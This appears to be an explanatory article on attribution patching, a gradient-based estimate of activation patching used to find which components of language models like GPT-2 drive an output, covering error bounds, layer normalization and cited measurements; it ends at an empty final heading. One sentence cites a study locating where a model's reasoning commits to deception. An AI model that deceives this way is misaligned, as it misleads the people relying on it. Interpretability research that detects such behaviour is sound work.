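# How the clean-to-corrupted activation gap and the choice of gradient point affect attribution patching

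## What does attribution patching estimate, and from which run is the gradient taken?

Attribution patching estimates which internal parts of a language model contribute to a particular output. It is a method from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. The direct way to test whether a part matters is to change its value while the model runs and see how the output changes. Large models have so many parts that testing them all this way usually takes too much compute, so researchers estimate the results from a gradient instead. This takes very little compute, but the estimate is badly wrong for some parts.

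Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the technique, uses two prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right continuation becomes "John". Despite its label, the corrupted prompt is still good English. The clean run and the corrupted run are the model's computations on the two prompts.

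Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, an early, small OpenAI model, performs it using 26 attention heads in seven groups. Researchers can therefore check new methods against this known circuit. GPT-2 small got only 79.7% of such prompts right in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

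Measuring the effect of a change requires a metric, a single number computed from the model's output. For this pair, the metric is the logit difference, which is the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives each candidate next word before converting the scores into probabilities. The subtraction removes anything that raises both scores equally, such as the model's recognition that a name should come next. It does not remove the model's fixed bias towards "John", which Nanda finds to be about 1 in GPT-2 small, where the total logit difference is about 3. That bias cancels only when the results are averaged over pairs with the roles of the prompts swapped.

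### The parts of the model

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, the model keeps a running total called the residual stream, which is a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. Every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its result back to it, according to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability.

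Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each position up to and including that one, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and brings over a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) neurons work at one position at a time. Each takes a weighted sum of the stream's contents, passes it through a curved function and writes the result back. Layer normalization rescales the stream to a standard size before a layer reads it, so the effect of adding something depends on its size relative to what the stream already holds.

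An activation is the value that a part of the model takes on a given prompt. The component is the part whose activation the researcher replaces, and it can be as small as one neuron at one position or as large as the whole residual stream at that position.

### Replacing an activation

Activation patching means replacing one component's activation, recomputing the later layers and measuring the change in the metric. The replacement usually comes from a run on the other prompt, and the patch can go from the clean run into the corrupted run or the reverse.

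Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. In the example, the researcher runs the model on the sentence whose answer is "Mary", overwrites one attention head's output with its value from the other sentence, and measures how far the logit difference falls. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, and the researcher measures how far the logit difference recovers towards "Mary". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

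Noising and denoising are different experiments, and reversing the sign of one result does not give the other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit whose output is right only if components A and B are both right. Noising A alone breaks the output, but denoising A alone has no effect because B still has its corrupted value. If either component is enough, denoising A restores the output and noising A has no effect because B still has its clean value. Unlike in most pairs, the model does the same task on both John and Mary prompts, so a researcher could swap the clean and corrupted labels without much harm. A third name in the corrupted sentence ("Charlie gave the bag to") removes that symmetry.

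The activation gap, written δ, is the vector from a component's current activation to its replacement. Each activation in GPT-2 depends only on the current and earlier tokens, and the two sentences are identical until the second "John". The gap is therefore exactly zero everywhere before that word, and patching there changes nothing. From that word on, the size of the gap depends on the component.

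### From a replacement to a slope

Write *a* for the component's current activation and *M* for the metric as a function of that activation, with the later layers free to respond and the rest of the input held fixed. The exact effect of the patch is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

If *M* were a straight line in the direction of δ, one would not need to run the patched model at all. The slope at *a*, times the distance, would give the answer. For a component with many numbers in it, the gradient ∇M(a) lists one slope for each number, and the estimate multiplies each slope by the corresponding entry of δ and adds the products:

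Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ.

Attribution patching computes only this first-order Taylor expansion of *M* around *a*. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the same notation and defines the error as Δ − Δ̂. The leading part of this error comes from the second-order term that the expansion omits.

Exact patching needs a new forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for every component, because each replacement changes what all the later layers compute. Attribution patching needs only three passes in total. A forward pass on each prompt records every activation, and subtracting one record from the other gives δ for every component. A single backward pass then applies the chain rule from the metric back towards the input to compute the gradient with respect to every activation. One backward pass is enough because every hypothetical patch starts from the same unpatched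 run. Estimating each component's effect then takes only a multiplication and a sum.

Nanda calculates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. Patching each head separately at each of 100 token positions takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass needs roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, and attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster. Nanda admits that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch whole heads first and then split up only the important ones. But that shortcut doesn't close the gap for fine-grained work on large models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations on a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter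 model, and a study that averages over many prompts has to multiply that figure by the number of prompts.

Because the estimate is linear, a head's score over the whole sentence is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers can't be added this way, because a later head's activation depends on the activations of earlier heads.

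Most users treat attribution patching as a filter. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the size of the estimate and then check the top of the list by exact patching. This check removes components with inflated scores, but it can't recover those left out because their large effects were underestimated. This is why Nanda, like Kramár and colleagues, worries more about false negatives than false positives.

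### Two conventions

The formula does not specify which run supplies *a*. The activations at which one takes the gradient are the linearization point, and researchers have taken them from either the clean or the corrupted run.

Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted run and patches clean values in:

(clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient on the corrupted run.

Nanda uses attribution patching to estimate the result of denoising. He prefers that direction because a single activation that flips the whole answer is stronger evidence than one that only affects it, though he notes that the method works the same way in reverse.

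Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, go in reverse. They score the connections between components, called edges, as well as allowing for components themselves, and they take the gradient on the clean run:

(corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient on the clean run.

Kramár and colleagues use the same expression for components. Both estimate the result of noising. They had automated circuit discovery in mind, where researchers usually noise more and more of the model and check what survives. They consider denoising an equally valid target but examined it only briefly.

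The two expressions use the same δ with opposite signs. Their gradients differ in more than sign, because the backward pass runs through different attention weights, neuron inputs and normalization factors in every layer. Each expression also approximates a different exact patching experiment, so the two scores for one head can disagree even when both are accurate.

Both conventions are still in use. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, define the estimate on the clean run, as does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of where a model's written reasoning commits to deception, takes gradients on the deceptive continuation and inserts activations from an honest one. The deceptive text could be called either "clean" or "corrupted". In all these works, the gradient comes from the run that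 receives the replacement activations.

Even a single paper can use the labels "clean" and "corrupted" inconsistently. Zhang and Wang introduce attribution patching as a linearization around a corrupted activation, but their general formula goes from "one input" to "the other". In their experiments, δ is the shift that a corruption produces, which fits a clean starting point better. Anyone comparing error figures between papers should check the formula and the experimental set-up before relying on the labels.

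### Where a straight line goes wrong

A linear estimate assumes that the slope at the starting point holds all the way to the replacement. It also assumes that the numbers inside the activation act independently, so that moving one of them does not alter the slope for another. Much of a transformer does behave this way, since adding to the residual stream is a linear operation. Nanda lists five places where it does not:

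- the softmax function that produces attention weights
- the curved functions inside MLP neurons
- the multiplication of attention weights by the content they carry
- layer normalization
- the final conversion of logits into probabilities (which the logit difference avoids)

A single curve can illustrate the problem. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, the attention weight is a sigmoid function of the match between key and query. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises through 0.5 at *x* = 0 and is almost flat where its value is near 0 or 1. Suppose that a patch moves the input *x* between two points on this curve, and that the metric is the height of the curve. Arithmetic then gives the following results.

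| Start | End | Slope at the start | Linear estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.105 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
| −6 | 0 | 0.0025 | +0.015 | +0.50 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.38 |
| 0 | −6 | 0.25 | −1.50 | −0.50 |

At x = −6 the curve is saturated: it is nearly flat, so the gradient is close to zero, and an estimate that starts there finds about 3% of the true change. In the model, this corresponds to a head that barely attends to a word in the current run but attends strongly to it after the patch. Kramár and colleagues identify this as one of two common ways in which attribution patching misses an important component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* makes the more general point that when the gradient at the clean activation is near zero, the score is small however much the activation matters.

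An unsuitable metric can give every component a score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore avoid the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the clean run. On the clean run itself, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so all its gradients are zero and so are the scores.

The estimate for the move from −2 to 0 is less wrong, and for a different reason. The starting slope is not negligible, but it more than doubles along the way. The rate at which the gradient changes along the activation gap is called curvature. For an activation with many entries, its second-order measure is δᵀHδ, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric at the linearization point. Curvature can make the estimate too high or too low. Syed and colleagues gradually moved one edge of a small model from its clean value to its corrupted value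 and recorded the metric at each step. The curve rose and then bent downward, so the straight line from the clean end overestimated the effect.

A curve can be nearly flat where it saturates and steep further on, so a small gradient at one point doesn't rule out a large change. In the table, the estimate for moving from −6 to 0 misses nearly all of the change, while the estimate for moving from 0 to −6 is three times too large. Over a stretch of two units, the estimates in both directions are tolerable. The accuracy of attribution patching on a real model therefore depends on how far the replacement moves the activation and where the gradient is measured.

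## How does the error grow with the size of the activation change?

When the starting point is fixed, the error of attribution patching, meaning the difference between its linear estimate and the true effect, depends only on the activation gap. Taylor's theorem describes how quickly this error grows with the gap.

### Splitting the error into two parts

Suppose that the component moves gradually from *a* to *a* + δ, and let *t* be the fraction of the way it has gone. At each point the metric has a slope along the path, ∇M(a + tδ) · δ. The true effect Δ is the average of this slope over the whole path, whereas the estimate Δ̂ uses only the slope at the start. The error is therefore the average amount by which the slope has changed:

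Δ − Δ̂ = ∫₀¹ [∇M(a + tδ) − ∇M(a)] · δ dt.

If the curvature is the same all along the path, the slope changes at the constant rate δᵀHδ. The total change is zero at the start and δᵀHδ at the end, so its average is half of δᵀHδ. If the curvature varies, there is also a remainder, Φ:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric at the starting point. For a component whose activation has many entries, δᵀHδ is the sum of δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ over every pair of entries. The terms with i = j come from the metric's curvature as one entry changes alone. The terms with i ≠ j arise because changing one entry alters the metric's slope with respect to another.

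Bounding the remainder requires a limit on how fast the curvature can change. Zhang and Wang assume that there is a finite constant L₃ such that, after a fraction *t* of the path, *H* differs from its starting value by at most L₃t‖δ‖. In this expression ‖δ‖ is the length of the gap, and the size of the difference between two matrices is the most that it can stretch a vector of length one. The curvature along the gap has then changed by at most L₃t‖δ‖³. A change in curvature at *t* affects the slope only over the remaining 1 − t of the path, so it counts with that weight. The integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, which gives

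|Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ / 6.

### Doubling the gap

If the direction of δ stays fixed and its length doubles, the linear estimate doubles, the quadratic term quadruples, and the bound on the remainder grows eightfold. While the gap is small, the quadratic term makes up nearly all of the error, so doubling the gap roughly quadruples the absolute error and doubles the relative error (the error divided by the estimate).

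Let κ be the curvature in the chosen direction, so that the quadratic term is ½κ‖δ‖². The remainder is guaranteed to be smaller in magnitude than this term when the gap ‖δ‖ is less than 3|κ|/L₃. For larger gaps, the rule may still hold, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The rule also fails where κ is zero, such as at the midpoint of the sigmoid. Starting from *x* = 0, a step of 0.5 produces an error of 0.0025, and a step of 1 produces an error about 7.5 times as large, 0.019. In a component with many numbers, κ can also be zero because positive and negative curvature cancel. The rule only compares steps in the same direction, so it doesn't imply that, of two attention heads, the one with the longer gap has the larger error.

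### A worked example

In this example, the metric is the sigmoid of the activation, which starts at 1. At that point, the sigmoid's value is 0.731, its slope is 0.197 and its second derivative is −0.091. The table shows what happens when the activation increases by 0.5, 1, 2 or 4.

| Gap | Linear estimate | True change | Error | Quadratic term | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.087 | −0.0118 | −0.0114 | −0.0004 |
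| 1 | 0.197 | 0.150 | −0.0469 | −0.0454 | −0.0014 |
| 2 | 0.393 | 0.222 | −0.1717 | −0.1817 | +0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.786 | 0.262 | −0.5242 | −0.7269 | +0.2027 |

The quadratic term accounts for about 96% of the error at a gap of 0.5 and 97% at a gap of 1. It exceeds the error by 6% at a gap of 2 and by 39% at a gap of 4. At a gap of 4, the linear estimate is three times the true value, and adding the quadratic term brings it down to 0.060, less than a quarter of the true value. The same kind of overshoot can make a second-order correction worsen the estimate in a real model, as happened on one task with Pythia-410M, a small open model.

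The first doubling of the gap multiplies the error by 4.0, the second by 3.7 and the third by 3.1. The factor approaches 2 for very large gaps. The sigmoid levels off at 1, so the true change can never exceed 0.269, while the estimate keeps growing by 0.197 per unit of distance.

Relative error depends on whether the error is divided by the estimate or by the true change. The four errors are 12%, 24%, 44% and 67% of the estimate, but 14%, 31%, 78% and 200% of the true change. Zhang and Wang's theory divides by the estimate because nobody knows the true effect before running the exact patch, but this makes the error of an overestimate look much smaller.

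The cubic bound holds here with L₃ = 1/24, because the sigmoid's third derivative never exceeds 1/24 in size between 1 and 5. The resulting bounds are two to six times the actual remainders. The quadratic term is certain to exceed the remainder in size for gaps up to 6.5, so at a gap of 4 it still has the same sign as the error, although its size is well off.

Nanda similarly expects the linear estimate to be adequate for an attention weight that moves from 0.3 to 0.7. On the sigmoid, the estimated change for that move is +0.36, and the true change is +0.40. For a move from 0.01 to 0.99, which starts where the sigmoid is saturated, the estimated change is +0.09, and the true change is +0.98.

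A sigmoid always rises, but a real metric need not. Nanda describes "backup" heads in GPT-2 small, which change what they attend to when the heads that normally copy the name stop working. Their nonlinear responses are substantial partway between the two runs but roughly cancel over the full step, so the true effect is close to zero even though the starting slope can give a large estimate. He considers this partly an advantage, because the wrong estimate draws attention to a head that exact patching of one component would miss.

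### Distance in language models

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested the effect of distance as part of a study of why language models sometimes answer correctly when words in the prompt are missing or misspelled. They moved the clean run's residual stream at the last prompt position 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way towards its value in the corrupted run. At each step they compared the true change in a logit with the change that the clean gradient predicted. This is noising with the gradient from the clean run, stopped at intermediate points. They used instruction-tuned models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

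When the activation change was 25% of the clean-to-corrupted gap, the linear prediction was close to the true change. At 100%, the errors were much larger. At 25%, errors on prompts where the corruption led the model to a wrong answer were about twice those on prompts the model still got right. At 100%, this ratio rose to about four, and in the final layer it was between six and eight.

The ratio grows with the step, but this doesn't quite establish Garg and Beck's inference that the failed prompts have more curvature and not merely longer gaps. If the errors in both groups grew with the square of the step, the ratio would be the same at every step, whatever the two curvatures were. The ratio doubles while the step quadruples, so terms beyond the quadratic one contribute, and a longer gap would bring in those terms too. The experiment better supports the simpler point that a gradient can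 be accurate over a quarter of the gap between two real prompts and poor over the whole gap.

The output stays close to linear over larger activation changes when only a single neuron is shifted. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct answer in seven models, from BERT to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The correlation between shift and output was strong throughout but weakened as the range grew. The researchers counted a neuron as linear if its correlation was at least 0.95. Within ±2, at least 92% of neurons met this threshold in six of the models, and 65% did in Qwen2.5-7B.

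That threshold is too lenient for judging attribution patching. A correlation measures how well the best-fitting line matches the points, but attribution patching uses the tangent at the starting point. The sigmoid in the worked example has a correlation of about 0.98 over shifts of ±2, so it would count as linear. But the tangent overestimates the effect of moving from 1 to 3 by 78%.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the gradient was close in magnitude to the fitted slope but often had the opposite sign. For a small enough shift, the gradient equals the slope, so a systematic sign difference probably comes from how they applied the shifts, not from curvature in the models.

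They also changed the activations of many neurons at once and compared the actual output with a prediction that summed the separate effects. The correlation fell as the number of neurons rose, but was still at least 0.7 with 4,096 neurons in both models tested. Interactions between neurons, which enter δᵀHδ through its mixed terms, probably caused this drop.

### Testing the cubic bound

Zhang and Wang tested the theory most directly. They compared attribution patching with exact activation patching in models from five families, from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B. They patched components including attention heads, MLP neurons and whole residual streams, and measured the effect on the log-probability of the correct next word or number.

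The experiments used three tasks. The first was indirect object identification, where swapping the two names produced the corrupted prompt. The second, Greater-Than, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer a number above 32. The third was completing factual statements. For the last two tasks, replacing the token at position 3 with a random one produced the corrupted prompt, which is a cruder change than swapping names.

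Their main measure of accuracy is the average size of the error on the five components with the largest true effects on a prompt, divided by the range of true effects over all components. For attribution patching on attention heads, this error was 18% for GPT-2 on indirect object identification and 69% for Pythia-410M on factual completion.

To test the cubic bound, Zhang and Wang needed a value for L₃. It can't be read directly off a trained network, so they estimated it separately for each attention head on each of 20 prompts. They computed a Hessian-vector product (HVP), the vector *H*δ, at the start, middle and end of the path. A second backward pass gives this vector without computing the full matrix *H*. For each pair of neighbouring points, they divided the size of the change in the HVP by the distance between the points and by the length of δ, and took the larger result as their estimate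 of L₃. They then checked whether L₃‖δ‖³/6 was at least as large as the error that remained after adding the quadratic term.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Head–prompt pairs | 2,877 | 4,152 |
| Median length of the gap | 0.73 | 4.81 |
| Median estimate of L₃ | 0.0014 | 0.0002 |
| Pairs for which the bound held | 82.4% | 95.0% |
| Median ratio of bound to actual remainder | 3.4 | 7.6 |

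The failures are consistent with the theorem, because three points along one direction give only a lower bound on L₃, and the inequality can fail when that estimate is too low. In GPT-2 the failures clustered in the first layer, where the median estimate of L₃ was 0.065, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 in the middle of the network and 0.0001 in the last layer. Zhang and Wang attribute the decline to the shorter path from later layers to the output. Gemma had no such trend, only occasional spikes. The test therefore supports the cubic bound as a description of most heads, but using the bound as a warning takes a lot of compute, because estimating L₃ requires three HVPs per head and prompt, including one at the patched activation.

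The bound held more often in Gemma than in GPT-2, even though the median remainder was about 19 times larger in Gemma (0.00035 against 0.000018). This was partly because the bound was looser in Gemma.

### Raw distance does not compare across models

The typical gap in Gemma was 6.6 times as long as in GPT-2. If the two models had the same slope and curvature per unit of distance, the relative error for Gemma's heads would be about 6.6 times as large. In Zhang and Wang's wider set of measurements, the median error of attribution patching on attention heads was 5.1% in GPT-2 and 7.4% in Gemma, or about 1.5 times as large.

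The length of the gap is a poor guide to the error unless we also know the slope and curvature of the network downstream. If we multiply a head's value weights by 10 and divide its output weights by 10, the model computes the same function, but the head's activation, and so its gap, becomes 10 times as long. The gradient shrinks by a factor of 10, the entries of *H* by 100 and L₃ by 1,000. The linear estimate, δᵀHδ and L₃‖δ‖³ therefore all stay the same, and so does the error.

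Training can also change the curvature, so a gap small enough for an accurate linear approximation in one version of a model may be too large in the next. Garg and Beck trained a small attention-only model further on moderately corrupted number sequences. The linearization error fell, even after they adjusted for the length of the gap. Before the extra training, the model got half its answers right when 40% of positions were corrupted. Afterward, it reached the same accuracy with 90% corrupted.

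### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that the error at an MLP neuron depends on the second derivative of the final metric, because the neuron's output still has to pass through the rest of the network. A simpler estimate, ½f″(z)δ², uses only the curvature of the neuron's activation function *f*, where *z* is the neuron's input and δ is the change in *z*. It is easy to compute because *f* is a known formula, but it leaves out the curvature of the rest of the network. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the attribution patching estimates with f″(z) gave errors above 750%, much worse than leaving them uncorrected.

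The chain rule helps to interpret this result. Write *G* for everything after the neuron, so that M = G(f(z)). Then

d²M/dz² = G″(f(z)) · f′(z)² + G′(f(z)) · f″(z).

The first term comes from curvature in the later network. The second is the curvature of the neuron's activation function, f″(z), multiplied by the slope *G*′ that converts a change in the neuron's output into a change in the metric. Comparing d²M/dz² with f″(z) alone leaves out this slope, which differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron. The correlation between the two could therefore be close to zero even if the activation function caused most of the error.

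Other measurements by Zhang and Wang suggest that the curvature of a neuron's activation function *f* is often the main source of error when the neuron's input is patched. Replacing the input with a new value has the same true effect as replacing the output with the value that *f* would produce from that input. The linear estimates differ because only the estimate for the input patch has to approximate *f*. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for patches before the activation function and 4% for patches after it.

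Zhang and Wang's conclusion that the error comes from the downstream network fits attention heads better than neurons. They patched each head's output before a purely linear step, so all of the curvature comes from the network after that step. For neurons, their evidence supports the narrower claim that f″(z) cannot predict the error without derivatives from the rest of the network.

### Limits of the theory

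The decomposition covers one component on one prompt, with the activation moving along a straight path. Replacing two components together adds a mixed term, δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, that is missing when each is analyzed separately. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs. Zhang and Wang don't give a bound for the whole network, because curvature can multiply from layer to layer. Their results apply to rankings of individual components and don't establish how a set of components behaves together.

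The theory also does not imply that errors cancel when averaged over prompts. Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-2 that a component's error tends to recur from one prompt to the next, and that the errors of many components on a single prompt share a sign. Averaging over more prompts of the same kind would leave much of this recurring error in place. Four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

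The cubic bound also requires the metric to be smooth along the whole path. The usual parts of a transformer are smooth. The third derivative of GeLU, GPT-2's activation function, never exceeds 0.78 in absolute value. Softmax is smooth everywhere, and layer normalization is smooth unless all the numbers it rescales are equal. ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, has a kink at zero. Its second derivative is zero on both sides, so the quadratic term vanishes and all of the error comes from crossing the kink. If the input starts at 1, the linear estimate is exact for a decrease of 1, but for a decrease of 2 it predicts an output change of −2 when the true change is −1.

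This matters for sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split activations into more interpretable features. Many of them use ReLU or keep only the few largest features, which introduces similar breaks. Zhang and Wang leave the size of the resulting error to future work.

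## What makes an activation change large for the model?

A long activation gap can leave a model's output almost unchanged. Stefan Heimersheim showed this on GPT-2 small in *Interim research report* (2024) by rotating the residual stream near the start of the network in random directions while keeping its length constant. The predicted probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. At that angle, the gap between the original and rotated vectors is 68% as long as the original vector.

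The length of δ is therefore a poor guide on its own. Whether a change is large for the model also depends on δ's length relative to the residual stream, its direction, whether it pushes nonlinear functions into a different part of their range, and how many layers come after it. Relative size and direction matter partly because of layer normalization.

### Layer normalization step by step

Each layer of GPT-2 reads the residual stream through layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and then divides by their standard deviation. A learned scale and shift follow, but these are linear and add no error. Let *x* be the stream after subtracting the mean, *d* the number of entries and *r* the length of *x*. The standard deviation is r/√d, so the normalized vector is

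n(x) = √d · x / r.

Its length is always √d, so only the direction of *x* affects what the layer receives.

We can split a small change δ to *x*, also with its mean subtracted, into a part δ∥ parallel to *x* and a part δ⊥ perpendicular to it.

1. The numerator changes by √d · δ. With *r* held fixed, this changes the output by √d · (δ∥ + δ⊥) / r.
2. The length *r* also changes, but only because of δ∥, since a tiny step at right angles to a vector doesn't alter its length. Dividing by the new length changes the output by −√d · δ∥ / r.
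3. In the sum of these two changes, δ∥ cancels. What remains is √d · δ⊥ / r.

The derivative therefore removes the part of the change parallel to the stream and multiplies the orthogonal part by √d/r, the same factor that normalization applies to the stream itself. The orthogonal part is rescaled, not strictly unchanged as Nanda describes it. The same δ has a smaller effect when the stream's norm *r* is larger.

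Suppose δ is a finite change orthogonal to *x*, with length ρ*r*. The derivative then overestimates the movement along δ by a factor of √(1 + ρ²). The stream's existing contents also shrink by this factor, because they now share a fixed total length with δ, and the derivative does not capture this. Both errors are about 0.5% when ρ is 0.1, but when ρ is 1, the overestimate is 41% and the missed shrinkage is 29%.

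### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the stream has only two entries, and normalization scales it to length 1. The metric is the first normalized entry minus the second, like a logit difference in which the first entry supports "Mary" and the second supports "John". At (10, 0), the normalized vector is (1, 0), the metric is 1 and its gradient is (0, −0.1).

| Stream before | Stream after | δ | Linear estimate | True change |
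|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (10, 1) | (0, 1) | −0.10 | −0.104 |
| (10, 0) | (20, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (−10, 10) | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| (100, 0) | (90, 10) | (−10, 10) | −0.10 | −0.117 |

For the small orthogonal change, the estimate is off by about 4%. Doubling the stream has no effect, and the estimate is correctly zero. But when (0, 10) replaces the whole vector, the estimate is only half of the true effect. It includes the added support for "John" but not the lost support for "Mary", because removing the old vector is a change parallel to the stream, and the derivative in that direction is zero. In the last row, the same δ is added to a stream ten times as long, and the error falls from 50% to 14% of the true change.

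This explains why Nanda found that attribution patching worked badly on the residual stream near the final layer. He had expected it to work almost perfectly there, because little remains after that point except the nearly linear step to the logits. He attributes the failure to layer normalization. After the last layer, the metric depends only on the stream's normalized direction, so the estimate for replacing the whole stream always omits the effect of removing its old contents.

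Nanda suggests treating the normalization factor as a constant when computing the gradient, which in the example means always dividing by 10. The estimate for replacing (10, 0) with (0, 10) becomes −2, which is correct, but the estimate for doubling the stream becomes +1 when the true change is 0. The fix should therefore work best when the clean and corrupted streams have similar lengths. Nanda considers it justified only if the model doesn't use layer normalization to compute anything important.

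Attribution patching is more accurate for small patches because they are usually close to orthogonal to the residual stream. In 768 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.04. Activations aren't random, but Nanda argues that most of what the stream holds is unrelated to the task being studied, so a single head's output is unlikely to align with the stream.

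### Which components give large errors?

Nanda's original 2023 comparison fits this account. He plotted attribution patching estimates against exact patching results for GPT-2 small on the name task. The two agreed well for the outputs of attention heads and for the queries, keys, values and attention weights inside them. They also agreed for the outputs of whole attention layers and of every MLP layer except the first. They agreed poorly for the first MLP layer and the residual stream, although the residual stream estimates still showed roughly where the important information was.

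His main explanation is relative size. Replacing the residual stream changes everything that later layers read at that position, and an early layer's output is a large share of the stream at that stage. For the first MLP layer, he adds a separate reason. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into scores, and the first MLP layer seems to give later layers a more useful version of the token's vector. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so there is little reason to expect the model to respond smoothly to points between two tokens' vectors.

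A whole residual stream also carries many pieces of information. A later layer may respond only when two of them are present together, as when "Bill" and "Gates" identify a person. Exact patching of the stream captures this combined effect, but a linear estimate adds the separate effects and misses the interaction.

Nanda gave plots for one small model and one task, and called the project incomplete. Zhang and Wang have since published median relative errors for several models, measured by replacing one word of a factual prompt with a random token.

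| Patched component | Median error of attribution patching |
|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% (Pythia-410M), 5.1% (GPT-2 small), 5.4% (Qwen2.5-1.5B), 7.4% (Gemma-2-2B) |
| Neuron, after the activation function | 4.3% (Pythia-410M), 6.2% (Pythia-2.8B) |
| Neuron, before the activation function | 32.8% (GPT-2 small), 35.2% (Pythia-410M), 35.4% (Pythia-2.8B) |
| Residual stream | 42.1% (GPT-2 small), 45.4% (Pythia-410M) |
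| Output of a whole MLP layer | 45.6% (Qwen2.5-1.5B) |

The figures for heads and the residual stream agree with Nanda's, but the figure for MLP layer outputs doesn't, since Nanda found good agreement for all but the first layer. Qwen is a different model from Nanda's, and the corruption and the measure of agreement were different too. On a scatter plot, components with large effects dominate the impression of agreement, whereas a median of relative errors gives equal weight to components with very small effects. The published figures don't show which difference is responsible.

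A low median can also hide a serious error in an important component. On the name task in GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who used exact patching to check only the top 20 heads from attribution patching would have missed it. Zhang and Wang report that such underestimates are typical of heads with a long clean activation, since swapping the names then produces a long gap. The gap on a particular prompt therefore may not be small, even though heads are a small type of component.

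### One neuron, two estimates

The sharpest contrast in the table is between patching a neuron's input and patching the same neuron's output. Both patches have the same true effect, so relative size can't explain the contrast. Only the estimate for the input patch has to approximate the activation function, because the estimate for the output patch uses the actual change in output from the two forward passes.

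If *f* is the activation function, *z* its input, δ the change in *z* and *G* everything after the neuron, the two estimates differ by

G′(f(z)) · [f(z + δ) − f(z) − f′(z)δ].

The expression in brackets is the error of a straight-line approximation to *f* alone, and it can be large. Suppose a patch moves the input of a GeLU neuron from −1 to 1. The neuron's output rises from −0.16 to 0.84, a change of 1. GeLU's slope at −1 is −0.083, so the estimate from the input is 2 × −0.083 ≈ −0.17, which has the wrong sign and size. If the rest of the network were linear, the estimate from the output would be exact.

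Measuring a neuron after its activation function needs no extra passes through the model, so when ranking neurons there is little reason to accept the larger error of measuring before it. Measuring after the function still leaves out the curvature of later layers, which probably accounts for most of the remaining 4 to 6% error.

### Direction

Two activation gaps of the same length can have very different effects on the model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured this in six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They took the residual stream from an early layer on short pieces of web text, rotated it towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and recorded how far the stream in the second-to-last layer moved. Some directions were random, and others represented a concept. One such concept direction was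 the average difference between activations on sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". When they measured the change in output probabilities instead, the most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive ones.

Attribution patching already accounts for part of this, because ∇M(a) · δ uses the slope in the direction of the patch. But the slope at a doesn't show whether a response that starts flat in that direction becomes steep later.

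Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested mixtures of two directions. If the response depended on a quadratic expression such as δᵀHδ, the rotations needed to reach a fixed response would trace an ellipse as the mixture varied. The rotations did so for random directions, but for concept directions the curve bulged outwards, with a fitted exponent of about 2.3, compared with 2 for an ellipse. For two equally sensitive concept directions, a rotation towards an even mixture therefore has to be about 5% larger than one towards either direction alone to reach the same response. The difference is small but appeared in all six models, so the curvature at the starting point doesn't fully describe how the response depends on direction.

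### The layers still to come

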